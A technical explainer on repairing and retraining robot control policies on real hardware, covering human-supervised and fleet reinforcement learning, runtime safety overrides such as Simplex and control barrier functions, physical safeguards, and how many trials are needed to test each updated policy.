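Luo and colleagues' robots assembled furniture, installed computer parts and fitted a timing belt. They started with no working policy, only 20 to 30 human demonstrations for most tasks, so their results reveal little about repairing a policy that has failed and more about the supervision that practice may need. An operator watched the robot and took over with a hand controller when it got stuck or was heading for trouble, which happened often at first and not at all by the end. After one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks, and six on the timing belt, the robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task. A policy that fails 3% of the time would do the same in about one of every 20 sets of 100 attempts.

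Without the operator's corrections, success depended heavily on the task. Starting from 200 demonstrations, the same method succeeded in 48% of attempts at inserting a memory card, 0% at assembling a car dashboard and 100% at flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every attempt at all three. Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, and they credit a low-level controller with keeping the random early movements safe enough. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a more recent example of the same approach, combines 20 demonstrations per task with human corrections and uses Luo and colleagues' method as a baseline.

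The T-shirt robots improved without corrections and the dashboard robots did not, probably because their starting policies differed. Amin and colleagues note that their method explores very little, which they consider reasonable when the policy already takes sensible actions. A policy that nearly passed its in-situ test may therefore be able to practise on its own, but one that fails most attempts will probably need a person to show it what success looks like. That person's time is a large part of the cost.

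### Learning as a fleet

A fleet of robots collects experience faster than one robot and can use it to train a single policy. Wang and colleagues' robots gathered about 60 robot-hours in four hours. The average score over eight tasks rose to 0.95, from 0.76 for the policy that imitated demonstrations.

Much of that rise came before the new practice started. The team first retrained the policy on 652.5 hours of existing recordings, including about 39 hours of failed attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored failures. Retraining alone brought the average to 0.88.

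| Tasks | Imitation only | After retraining on recordings | After new practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grocery tasks | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Four long tasks, such as making tea | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| All eight | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The grocery averages come from the published scores for each task. On those tasks, almost no failures remained for new practice to repair. On the long tasks, new practice contributed about half of the gain, with less than a tenth as much data as the recordings. A developer with a failed policy and a good archive should therefore probably retrain offline first and then check how much of the failure remains.

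The scores for the long tasks average the credit earned on each step, so they are not success rates. Each task has five to eight steps, and a step earns half a point if the robot needs a second try or does it slightly imperfectly. A robot that completes seven steps perfectly and fails the eighth scores 0.875, even if the failed step was essential, such as serving the tea.

The results from the 96-robot fleet are easier to interpret. The success rate of its phone-packaging policy rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with failures falling from 25 to 2 per 120 trials. The trials used two robots that had not contributed training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same kind. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials.

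*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses an unusually simple learning method with no critic. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten passages that look most similar, and trains the policy more often on the actions in those passages. The policy never imitates a failed action. This works only if some robot in the fleet has already got through a similar situation. The method would help the robot arm with the sticking joint if another arm had happened to succeed by pushing a little harder.

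Sharing one policy also keeps a thousand vehicles from each developing a different one, although robots may briefly run different versions during training. But a bad update can reach every robot. Sending each new version to one or two supervised robots first would limit the harm.

Although described as deployed, both fleets learned under human supervision. Operators could take over from Wang and colleagues' robots at any time. In the 96-robot system, people labelled every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a company article about the 16-robot system, anticipates robots that learn in homes and shops, but also acknowledges that the pretrained policy may not be ready for deployment. In a customer's home, such a policy would be running without an operator beside it.

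### Task success and safety

None of these experiments tested a safety requirement before and after practice.

| Experiment | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice | Human help | Falls or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, walking | Frequent falls or little progress | Few or no falls | Under 2 hours on the lawn, under 2.5 on each indoor surface | Occasional repositioning | Falls and malfunctions, no count |
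| Luo and colleagues, assembly and other tasks | No working policy | 100% success | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours per task | Frequent corrections, falling to zero | Motherboard parts unharmed, no wider count |
| Amin and colleagues, T-shirt collar | Often failed | 97% success | 1,200 attempts | Success labels, no corrections | No count among the main results |
| Wang and colleagues, eight tasks | Average score 0.76 | Average score 0.95 | About 60 robot-hours, plus 652.5 hours of recordings | Takeovers, no count | No count |
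| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packaging | 79.2% success | 98.3% success | 96 robots in parallel | Success labels and resets | A robot fault every 22 minutes on average |

The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to the faults in the last row, such as lost connections, low batteries and joints reaching their limits. A joint reaching its limit may be a sign of unsafe movement or just a nuisance, and the downtime figure doesn't show which.

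Wang and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly model safety. Their robots earn reward only for finishing the task, so a robot could pack every shoebox correctly and still swing an elbow through the space where a worker stands.

Learning may also make robots less safe by making them faster. Amin and colleagues' reward subtracts a point for every time step, and Wang and colleagues' discount makes an early success worth slightly more than a late one. Their robots finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than the imitation policy. Some of that time was saved through fewer failures and less hesitation, which is harmless. But if the robots also moved their arms faster, a robot that passed a limit on speed or contact force before practice might fail it afterwards. The developer has to measure speed and force separately, because the task score would only show the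 improvement.

### Getting worse before getting better

A policy can perform worse when it starts learning on the machine, even if it improves later. The usual cause is a critic whose ratings are wrong for the new conditions. Wang and colleagues note that critics trained on recordings can be too pessimistic, and that online learning depends on rating actions that are not in the recordings.

A pessimistic critic can cause a drop in success. Suppose a robot's usual way of gripping a cup succeeds 80% of the time, but the critic rates it at only 0.5. During practice the robot tries another grip, which succeeds 60% of the time, and the critic soon learns to rate it correctly at 0.6. The learner then shifts the policy towards the worse grip. Success drops from 80% towards 60%, and it may stay there for a while because the robot uses the old grip less often and collects little new evidence about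 it. An overoptimistic critic causes similar trouble by steering the robot towards actions that have never worked.

The problem is worse if the developer kept the policy but discarded the critic, which can happen when the released software includes only the policy. A new critic starts with arbitrary ratings, and its first corrections could ruin a policy that was only slightly wrong. The developer can reduce this risk by running the existing policy for a while so that the critic learns before the policy changes. Smith and colleagues kept the critics they had trained in the simulator and also collected 5,000 time steps of real experience, about two and a half minutes of walking, before the first update.

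Human help can mislead the critic too. If an operator takes over early and completes most of the task, the critic learns that the situation before the takeover leads to success, even though it does so only with the operator's help. Luo and colleagues found that such long interventions made the critic overrate the policy and could make training unstable. They recommend short, specific corrections, with the robot working on its own in between.

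Amin and colleagues' box-folding robots show a drop on a longer time scale. In each of two rounds, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. They completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than at the start, but about twice as many after the second. The success rate rose in both rounds, so the robots apparently became more reliable but slower, and then recovered their speed. A factory would have rejected the first update if it required higher output, but would have seen progress if it required higher reliability.

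Some of the drop is deliberate, because a learning policy acts partly at random. Smith and colleagues left this randomness in during practice and removed it for the final tests, so test results can look better than the same policy's behaviour while it is learning. In service, people nearby would be exposed to the policy while it is still learning. A gate can stop a bad set of parameters, but it cannot remove the risk from these random trial actions.

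### Losing skills that had passed

A network can also lose old skills while it learns new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because the network uses the same weights in many situations, so a change that improves its performance in one can worsen it in another.

Learning that repairs one failure can cause another, even in a policy with a single adjustable number. For example, an arm's shoulder joint might stop 1.4 degrees short of its target because of friction, while its elbow moves freely. The policy adds the same extra angle, w, to every target, and each joint has to finish within 1 degree of its target to pass. At first w is 0, so the elbow passes and the shoulder fails. The robot practises shoulder movements until w reaches 1.4. The shoulder now reaches its target exactly, but the elbow overshoots by 1.4 degrees and fails the test it used to pass.

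If half of the practice involves the elbow, the learner looks for the value of w that minimises

(1.4 − w)² + w²

The answer is 0.7, and both joints pass. A real network has millions of weights and could learn to treat the joints differently, but only if its training continues to include both.

For this reason, the standard precaution is to mix old and new experience. Wang and colleagues draw about half of each training batch from older recordings. During online learning, they also freeze the large part of the network that interprets images and instructions, and change only the part that generates movements. With their full method, no task scored lower after new practice than before it.

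A simpler version of the critic did less well. The average score over the eight tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.88 during online learning, but the score for restocking a freezer fell from 1.00 to 0.92. That drop could be chance if the test was short, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop and released the update.

Amin and colleagues instead started each round from the original pretrained model and trained it on all of the data for the task, because this helped to prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. This takes more computing, but only errors in the data carry over from one round to the next, not errors in the weights.

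Smith and colleagues' robot learned each surface separately, and they emptied the replay buffer when they moved from the simulator to the real world because the physics might be quite different. That makes sense for learning to walk on a lawn, but it also removes the flat-ground experience that could have protected the original gait. The experiment shows that a gait can adapt, but they did not test whether the robot could still walk on flat ground afterwards.

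Training on old data preserves a system's behavior only in the situations that data covers. The 96-robot system keeps a rolling window of successful attempts, so older ones eventually drop out, and it trains more often on passages that resemble recent failures. Both choices make sense for packaging more phones, but they could make the system less safe in rare events. Suppose a robot passed a test in which someone reached across its table, and nobody has done so for the past month. The window may no longer contain an example, and the policy could lose the right response without any change in its daily success rate. To prevent this, the developer has to keep such cases in the training data permanently and repeat the old test on each new version.

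## How can people and equipment be protected while the policy is still failing?

A policy that learns on the real machine tries some actions at random and may get worse before it improves. Engineers therefore need protection that works however badly the policy behaves. Some protection comes from runtime assurance, which is software that checks each action before the motors carry it out. The rest is physical, such as a fence or a lower top speed.

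### Checking each action

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*. The policy proposes an action, and a checker predicts the state the machine would then be in. If the fallback controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a version of the switching rule that amounts to

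action taken = π(s) if F(s, π(s)) is in R, and b(s) otherwise

Here s is the current state, π(s) is the policy's proposed action, and F(s, π(s)) is the predicted state after that action. R is the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on, and b(s) is the fallback controller's action.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A vehicle one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second hasn't hit anything, but it probably can't avoid the wall.

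Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and has a delay of 0.3 seconds before its brakes respond. It then needs

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, the vehicle has to stay at least 1.8 metres from any obstacle at this speed. The checker runs every 0.1 seconds. When the obstacle is 2.1 metres away, the policy proposes holding the current speed. This step would bring the distance down to 1.9 metres, so the vehicle carries on. The same proposal at the next step would bring it down to 1.7 metres, so the fallback controller brakes instead. The vehicle stops 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

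For a vehicle that only has to brake, this formula describes the whole recoverable region. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the region in advance or have the checker simulate the fallback controller at every step. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the checker simulated up to 100 steps for each decision. Calculating the region in advance makes the check faster, but it's hard to define the region precisely without being too cautious.

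### Correcting an action

Simplex leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then replaces its action completely. Another approach is to change the action by as little as possible, using a *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The machine's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f(x) is the change that happens without any action, and g(x) describes the effect of the action. The condition on u is

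∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

∇h(x) describes how h changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which h changes over time. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the machine can approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the boundary, h must not decrease.

For the braking vehicle, ignoring the delay, we can use

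h = √(2 × braking rate × distance) − speed

The square root is the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop in the remaining distance. At 1 metre from the obstacle this is 2 metres per second, so a vehicle moving at 1.5 has h = 0.5. If α(h) is h per second, the condition requires an acceleration of at most −1 metre per second squared. When the policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes gently at that rate. If the vehicle were moving at 0.5 metres per second instead, it could accelerate a little.

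In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) combined six barriers in one filter for drones that imitated one spacecraft inspecting another. The collision barrier had the same square-root form, while others kept the craft within range and limited its speed. With several barriers, engineers have to show that at least one available action satisfies all of them at once.

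### Retraining the policy after an override

In the original Simplex design, the policy stays disabled after an override until a person re-enables it. This may end the mission, and the policy learns nothing from its mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that retrains the policy and then returns control to it.

While the fallback controller drives, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. The software simulates each one for a single step and stores the result in the replay buffer. An action that would take the machine out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty. For a simulated rover, the penalty was 20,000 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. The learner updates the policy at every step until the policy regains control.

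The learner adds random noise to the actions it stores, but the machine never carries out the noisy versions. Nobody near the machine is therefore exposed to random trial actions, a risk that remains with gated updates.

The rover gets its policy back when every obstacle is at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres

away. The first term is the distance the rover covers in five steps of 0.1 seconds at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rest is a safety margin of 0.2 metres, a braking distance of 0.2 metres from top speed, and a small allowance for obstacles between the sensors. At top speed the fallback controller takes over at about 0.41 metres, so the difference keeps control from switching back and forth. Phan and colleagues' other two systems, a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, simulate the retrained policy for ten steps and return control if none of them would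 trigger an override.

Neither rule tests the new policy as a whole. The rover's rule depends only on the space around the rover, so even a policy that retraining had ruined would regain control in open space. Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of rule does not affect safety, because the override remains active, but this is true only if the override works.

They compared the policies before and after retraining, without the fallback controller, from the same 1,000 random starting states.

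| Simulated system | Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | About 71,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 61 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 4,477 | 976 | 0 |

The rover also reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Three million further updates of ordinary training reduced its unrecoverable runs only to 78, so retraining near the edge of the recoverable region seems much more efficient.

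These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the pancreas and pendulum policies, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing. More importantly, they ran everything in simulation and left differences between the checker's model and the real machine to future work. Their experiments therefore did not cover a policy that failed its in-situ test because of a reality gap.

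In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) address the reality gap by letting a policy trained in a simulator keep learning on the real machine. The fallback controller takes over before the machine reaches the edge of its safe region, brings it back towards the middle, and returns control after a set time. The two controllers run in parallel, so a takeover doesn't have to wait for software to start. They tested the design on a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and on a real four-legged robot.

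A small network can be retrained in about the time an override lasts. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), retraining on a laptop finished an average of 0.285 milliseconds after the policy was due to regain control, which is less than a tenth of a control step. The large models used for tasks such as folding shirts and making tea would take far longer to retrain.

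### Shields and cost limits

Simplex and barrier filters are examples of *safe exploration*, which aims to keep the machine safe throughout training. Another example is a *shield*, which blocks or replaces actions that break a formal rule, such as "never enter the loading bay while the light is red". *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022) describes shields that remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Other shields correct the choice afterwards. Early shields needed a finite list of states and actions, so engineers had to approximate a robot's continuous movements.

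A limit on the average safety cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, gives weaker protection. Suppose a harmless bump counts as 1 point, a crushed hand counts as 10,000, and the limit is 2 points per mission. A policy that crushes one hand in every 5,000 missions averages 2 points and satisfies the limit. A stricter limit makes the accident rarer but doesn't forbid it. The learner may also have no data on the accident, because this policy has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 missions without one.

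The limit also applies to the policy the learner finally reaches, not to the actions it tries while learning. Hamilton concludes that cost limits cannot be used to train on real hardware. That conclusion seems too strong, since a team could add a separate override, but a cost limit alone is not enough when training near people.

Some methods learn to predict danger instead. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes one that learns from recorded violations how likely an action is to cause a new violation, and switches to a recovery policy if the probability is too high. The method may fail in situations unlike any in the recordings.

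Their own method also has a fallback policy, but that policy guarantees only that the machine reaches its goal and stays there. It does not prevent safety violations along the way. A team therefore has to check what a fallback controller guarantees before relying on it.

### Overrides that learn

A checker's predictions depend on a model of the machine, and that model can become inaccurate during use. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) note that wind or an added load can invalidate the safety guarantee of a drone's barrier function. Their filter learns the effect of the disturbance during flight. They tested it on a 38-gram drone that had to keep its distance from an obstacle in an 18-kilometre-per-hour wind.

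The later version in *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the error in its learned model. A small neural network learns the difference between the standard model and the drone's actual movement, and updates twice a second. The software re-estimates the remaining error ten times a second, and the controller chooses a safe action 100 times a second. When the estimated error is large, the filter keeps the drone further away.

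In simulations with changing disturbances, this learning filter had no safety violations. Another adaptive method, with a simpler model, spent 42.5% of its time in the unsafe region around a single obstacle, even after careful tuning. A filter that assumed worst-case disturbances was also safe, but it stayed about 1.6 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.36 metres for the learning filter.

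The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Pan and colleagues set the error estimate to cover the true error only 60% of the time, because a stricter setting made the filter too cautious at first. The simulated robots did better than that, but a safety case for a machine near people needs a stronger guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that neither the drone's dynamics nor its path changes too abruptly. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre between updates, because the learned model updates every half second.

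Other recent work leaves similar gaps. *FAITH* (2026) trains its filter alongside the policy, but notes that the learned filter is an approximation, so the mathematical result behind it does not guarantee the deployed controller's safety. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns both the machine's model and the barrier, and leaves friction limits, getting stuck in front of obstacles and transfer to hardware as open problems. On a real ground robot in *ORN-CBF* (2025), model errors and sensor noise sometimes pushed the barrier value slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions.

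A learning override also changes the safety case. If its model changes every half second, earlier tests of it go out of date, just as tests of the policy do. Freezing the override and giving it generous margins is less efficient, but makes the evidence much easier to maintain.

### Does a good override make the failed test harmless?

A failed test still matters if an override was active during it and the machine broke a rule that the override should have enforced. In that case, a developer cannot claim that the override will catch whatever the policy gets wrong. If the override was not active, the team can repeat the test with it on before any learning begins.

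Even a successful repeat would not prove that people and equipment are protected, because the override depends on a sufficiently accurate model, timely sensing and a safe state that the machine can reach. The fault that caused the failed test can affect any of these.

Suppose the braking vehicle failed its test because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, and its true braking rate is 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. If the engineers took the override's braking rate from the same simulator, the override relies on the same wrong number as the policy and may start braking only 1.8 metres from the obstacle. The vehicle travels 0.6 metres before its brakes respond, which leaves 1.2 metres when it needs 2 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second.

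Delays can have the same effect. The formula for Phan and colleagues' rover includes no reaction delay. During a delay of 0.25 seconds at top speed, the rover would travel 0.2 metres, which is its whole safety margin. And if the policy missed a glass door because its camera cannot detect glass, an override that uses the same camera will miss it too.

Some machines have no simple safe state. A rover can stop, but a flying drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The fallback controller for Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas turns off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so the override has to predict the patient's response early enough. Phan and colleagues also mention that the patient's real physiological values often differ from those used in training.

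How much the override helps therefore depends on the cause of the failure.

| Why the policy failed | Likely effect on the override |
|---|---|
| Too little practice | Little, if the override covers the untrained situations |
| Wrong reward | Little, if engineers wrote the safety rules separately |
| Reality gap | Wrong predictions, if both relied on the same model |
| Missing information | The same blind spot, if both use the same sensors |
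| Wrong requirement | The override may enforce the wrong limit |

An override therefore protects well against a badly chosen reward, but it is doubtful protection against a reality gap, which is the main reason for learning on the platform.

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the override separately. For example, they can measure the vehicle's braking on the worst floor it will drive on and set the override using a pessimistic value. With a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the override would have to act 2.8 metres from the obstacle instead of 1.8. The vehicle would be safer, but it might no longer get through a crowded warehouse.

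The override also enforces only the rules that someone has written down, so it would not stop the delivery vehicle from driving in reverse if nobody had thought to forbid that.

### How overrides change what the policy learns

An override can train the policy to act unsafely. Suppose the policy proposes full speed towards a wall and the fallback controller brakes. If the replay buffer stores "full speed" with the safe result, the critic learns that full speed near a wall is safe. Luo and colleagues found that long human takeovers cause a similar problem.

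Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 policies in simulation. They tested the final policies with the override on and off, and ran each setup with ten random starts. In two of the tasks, a spacecraft had to dock with another without approaching too fast. The table gives success rates for an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience.

| Task | Penalty for overrides during training | Success with override | Success without |
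|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The two-dimensional docking policy clearly came to depend on the override. A penalty reduced this dependence but also reduced success with the override on. In three dimensions, the penalised policy did equally well with the override on or off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is always possible and is partly a matter of chance, since policies trained the same way from different random starts can turn out differently.

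Training without an override and penalising actual violations gave the most consistent results across all the experiments, but it isn't an option on a real machine near people. When training has to be safe, the recommended approach is to penalise overrides. A Simplex filter with a precalculated safe region worked best in the experiments. It interferes only at the last moment, so the policy gathers more varied experience.

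Phan and colleagues found a starker difference when they trained pendulum policies from scratch. When the learner stored the fallback controller's action in place of the policy's unsafe one, the resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When it stored the unsafe action with a penalty, they did so in none. Storing only the fallback action leaves the unsafe one out of the learner's records, so training does little to discourage it. Both learning algorithms they tried gave the same result.

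Cao and colleagues do store the fallback controller's actions. Their policy is pretrained, adds its output to that of a fixed controller, and has a reward designed to keep it within the safe region, so the two results may not conflict. A team should still test its own combination of learner and override.

Some researchers think it is acceptable for a policy to depend on its safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not reduce a policy's final performance, as long as the same filter stays on in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the override during training led to worse policies.

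A policy can also come to need the filter less as it trains. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and much less as training progressed. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot policy trained only with a filter did much worse when the filter was switched off, but one that also earned a safety reward could reach its goal without the filter.

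These findings are consistent with each other if we treat the override as part of the controller. A policy's dependence on the override does little harm while the override works and stays the same. But after a failed test, engineers may well correct the override's friction value or move its boundary. A policy that learned with the old override may behave differently with the new one, so engineers should repeat the tests of the whole system after such a change.

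Dependence also removes a layer of protection. Suppose the override fails once in every 1,000 times that it has to act. If the policy needs it once an hour, there will be an unprotected mistake about every 1,000 hours. If the policy needs it once in 100 hours, the average rises to 100,000 hours. Teams should therefore test the policy without the override as well, in a simulator or at a speed where mistakes are harmless. (Watching how often overrides occur across many missions is a separate job for monitoring.)

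### Fences, speed limits and operators

Physical measures help because many still work when the software's model is wrong. Dunlap and colleagues flew their drones inside a caged aviary and tracked them with a motion-capture system. Besides the spacecraft filter, they used a separate laboratory filter, based on a model of the drones themselves, that kept the drones from hitting each other or the walls and limited their acceleration. The policies did not learn during these flights, but the setup would suit a policy that did, because the laboratory filter and the cage would still be in place if the spacecraft filter failed.

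A restricted site works best when the fence is beyond the machine's longest possible stopping distance, calculated for the worst floor and a late response. People should be able to enter only when the machine has no power. The site also has to resemble the place of use closely enough for the practice to be worthwhile, which may require the same flooring, loads and lighting.

Halving a vehicle's speed reduces both its braking distance and the energy of a collision to a quarter. On the slippery floor, the vehicle with the wrong model was still braking when it hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second. With a top speed of 1 metre per second instead of 2, the same faulty override would start braking 0.75 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle would hit it at about 0.3 metres per second, with about a sixteenth of the energy.

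Limits on motor torque also limit how hard a robot can push. A one-metre arm whose shoulder motor produces at most 50 newton-metres can press on a person with at most about 50 newtons at the hand, if it pushes steadily and gravity does not add to the force. An impact can produce much more force, because that also depends on the arm's weight and speed. Engineers should put these limits in the motor electronics or another part that the learning software cannot change. The limits may, however, prevent the policy from practising what it failed at. For example, a robot arm will not learn to free a sticking joint if the limit is below the torque needed to move it.

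Trained operators can recognise problems that no rule covers, such as an odd noise or a robot that keeps drifting towards a doorway. They are less useful against fast mistakes. If an operator takes one second to press the stop button, the 2-metre-per-second vehicle travels 2 metres before it starts braking, then needs another 1.6 metres to stop. The operator would have to react when the obstacle was still at least 3.6 metres away, before anything looked wrong. Operators may also pay less attention as the policy improves and emergencies become rare, so a team should limit the length of shifts and practise emergency stops.

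Most of these measures are easier to provide during supervised learning than in service. A home or a pavement has no fence, and the customer is not a trained operator. A developer can keep the speed and force limits, but has to rely on the override for much of the protection that the fence and the operator provided.

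## How much testing does each updated policy need?

After training a policy further behind a fence, developers must test whether the new version meets the safety requirement that the old one failed. The number of trials they need depends on how rare failures must be and on how many versions they test before one passes.

### Testing a single policy

Suppose a robot has to fail in fewer than 1% of its missions. If its true failure rate is p and the missions are independent of each other, then

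chance of n missions without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 clean trials, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other numbers of trials, a handy approximation is

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Robot researchers often run far fewer trials. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) reports that fewer than 50 is common. Even if 50 trials all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6% at 95% confidence.

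A policy that fails in 0.5% of missions, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The team can allow one failure, but it then needs 473 trials for the same confidence, and it has to choose this option before testing starts.

Repeating nearly identical trials adds little evidence. If the robot runs ten times from each of 30 starting positions, and the position largely determines whether it fails, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 10%.

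Testing alone becomes impractical when accidents are very rare, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note for self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation from RAND, a research organisation, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show a fatality rate of about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If their policy changed every week, each version would cover about 0.15% of it.

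### Testing one version after another

Suppose the robot keeps learning and the team tests 20 successive versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The team would then release an unsafe policy with a perfect test record. Clearly worse versions are less of a concern, since a policy that fails in 2% of missions has only a 0.2% chance of passing. But a policy that is improving after a failed test may stay close to the limit for a long time.

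The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of versions. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25%, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 597.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one version | For each of 20 versions | For each of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 | 7,598 |

If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the team can give version k an allowance of 5% / (k × (k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than 5%. For a 1% limit, the first version then needs 368 clean trials, the 20th needs 900 and the 100th needs 1,216.

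Versions that pass take up most of the testing time. A version that fails in 5% of missions has its first failure after 20 trials on average, and the team can stop there, but a version that passes has to complete all 597. With five-minute trials, that would take about three hours even on Wang and colleagues' 16 robots.

Only the versions the team tests for release count towards the 20. The policy can change thousands of times between tests without using any of the error allowance.

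### When the robot practises on the test

The calculations so far assume that each trial is new to the policy. Suppose instead that a team tests a policy on 300 fixed layouts and it fails in 15 of them, or 5%. The robot then practises on those 15 until it manages them all. If it has learned only those layouts, it will score perfectly on the same test but still fail in 5% of new layouts. If it has learned something more general, its true failure rate may have dropped to 1%. Because of this *test contamination*, the team cannot tell the two cases apart by repeating the test.

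Ordinary software has the same problem. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* explains that reusing test cases biases reliability estimates, because the changes to the software depend on the earlier test results.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that tests and repairs policies for playing *Super Mario Bros.* or navigating grids. The software searches for dangerous situations and starts the policy in them. If the policy fails, the software collects examples of safe behaviour near the failed states, retrains the policy on them and tests it again. This fixed most of the unsafe behaviour that the tests had found, whereas training for longer did not produce safer policies. These results are good evidence for targeted practice, but when the situations in the test also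 guide the repair, passing the test is weak evidence about the failure rate in other situations.

Test contamination is easy to overlook when a robot learns on its own platform. If learning stays on during the test, the robot stores the test trials in its replay buffer and trains on them. Even if the team switches learning off, the robot may have already practised at the same site, on the same floor and under the same lights.

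The usual remedy is for an independent tester to draw some scenarios at random from the expected conditions of use and keep them away from both the developers and the replay buffer. The 15 failed layouts are still worth repeating, because a policy that fails them again has not been repaired, but only the held-back scenarios count towards the 299.

The tester can reuse held-back scenarios a limited number of times by revealing very little about the results. Suppose the tester has 597 scenarios and reports only that a version failed, without saying where or how soon. The developers then learn nothing about the scenarios that they could use to shape the next version. The tester can use the same set on up to 20 versions, stopping when one passes, with a total error of at most 5%. If the tester reveals even one failed scenario, the team needs a new set.

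The updated policy also needs testing at new sites, because a robot that passes all its trials in one warehouse may have adapted to that warehouse. Even if it passes at three sites chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it would fail is 63%. Teams can rarely test at dozens of sites, so they should pick ones that differ in the condition that caused the failure, such as how slippery the floor is.

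### Keeping the old policy unless the new one passes

Some learning algorithms have a statistical test built in. Thomas and colleagues developed *high-confidence policy improvement* for digital marketing, where a company wants to replace its policy only if the new one is very likely to be better. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), they describe a broader class, *Seldonian algorithms*, which have to satisfy

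Pr(g(policy returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures how far a policy exceeds a limit, and δ is the allowed chance of error. For the robot, g could be the failure rate minus 1%, and δ could be 5%.

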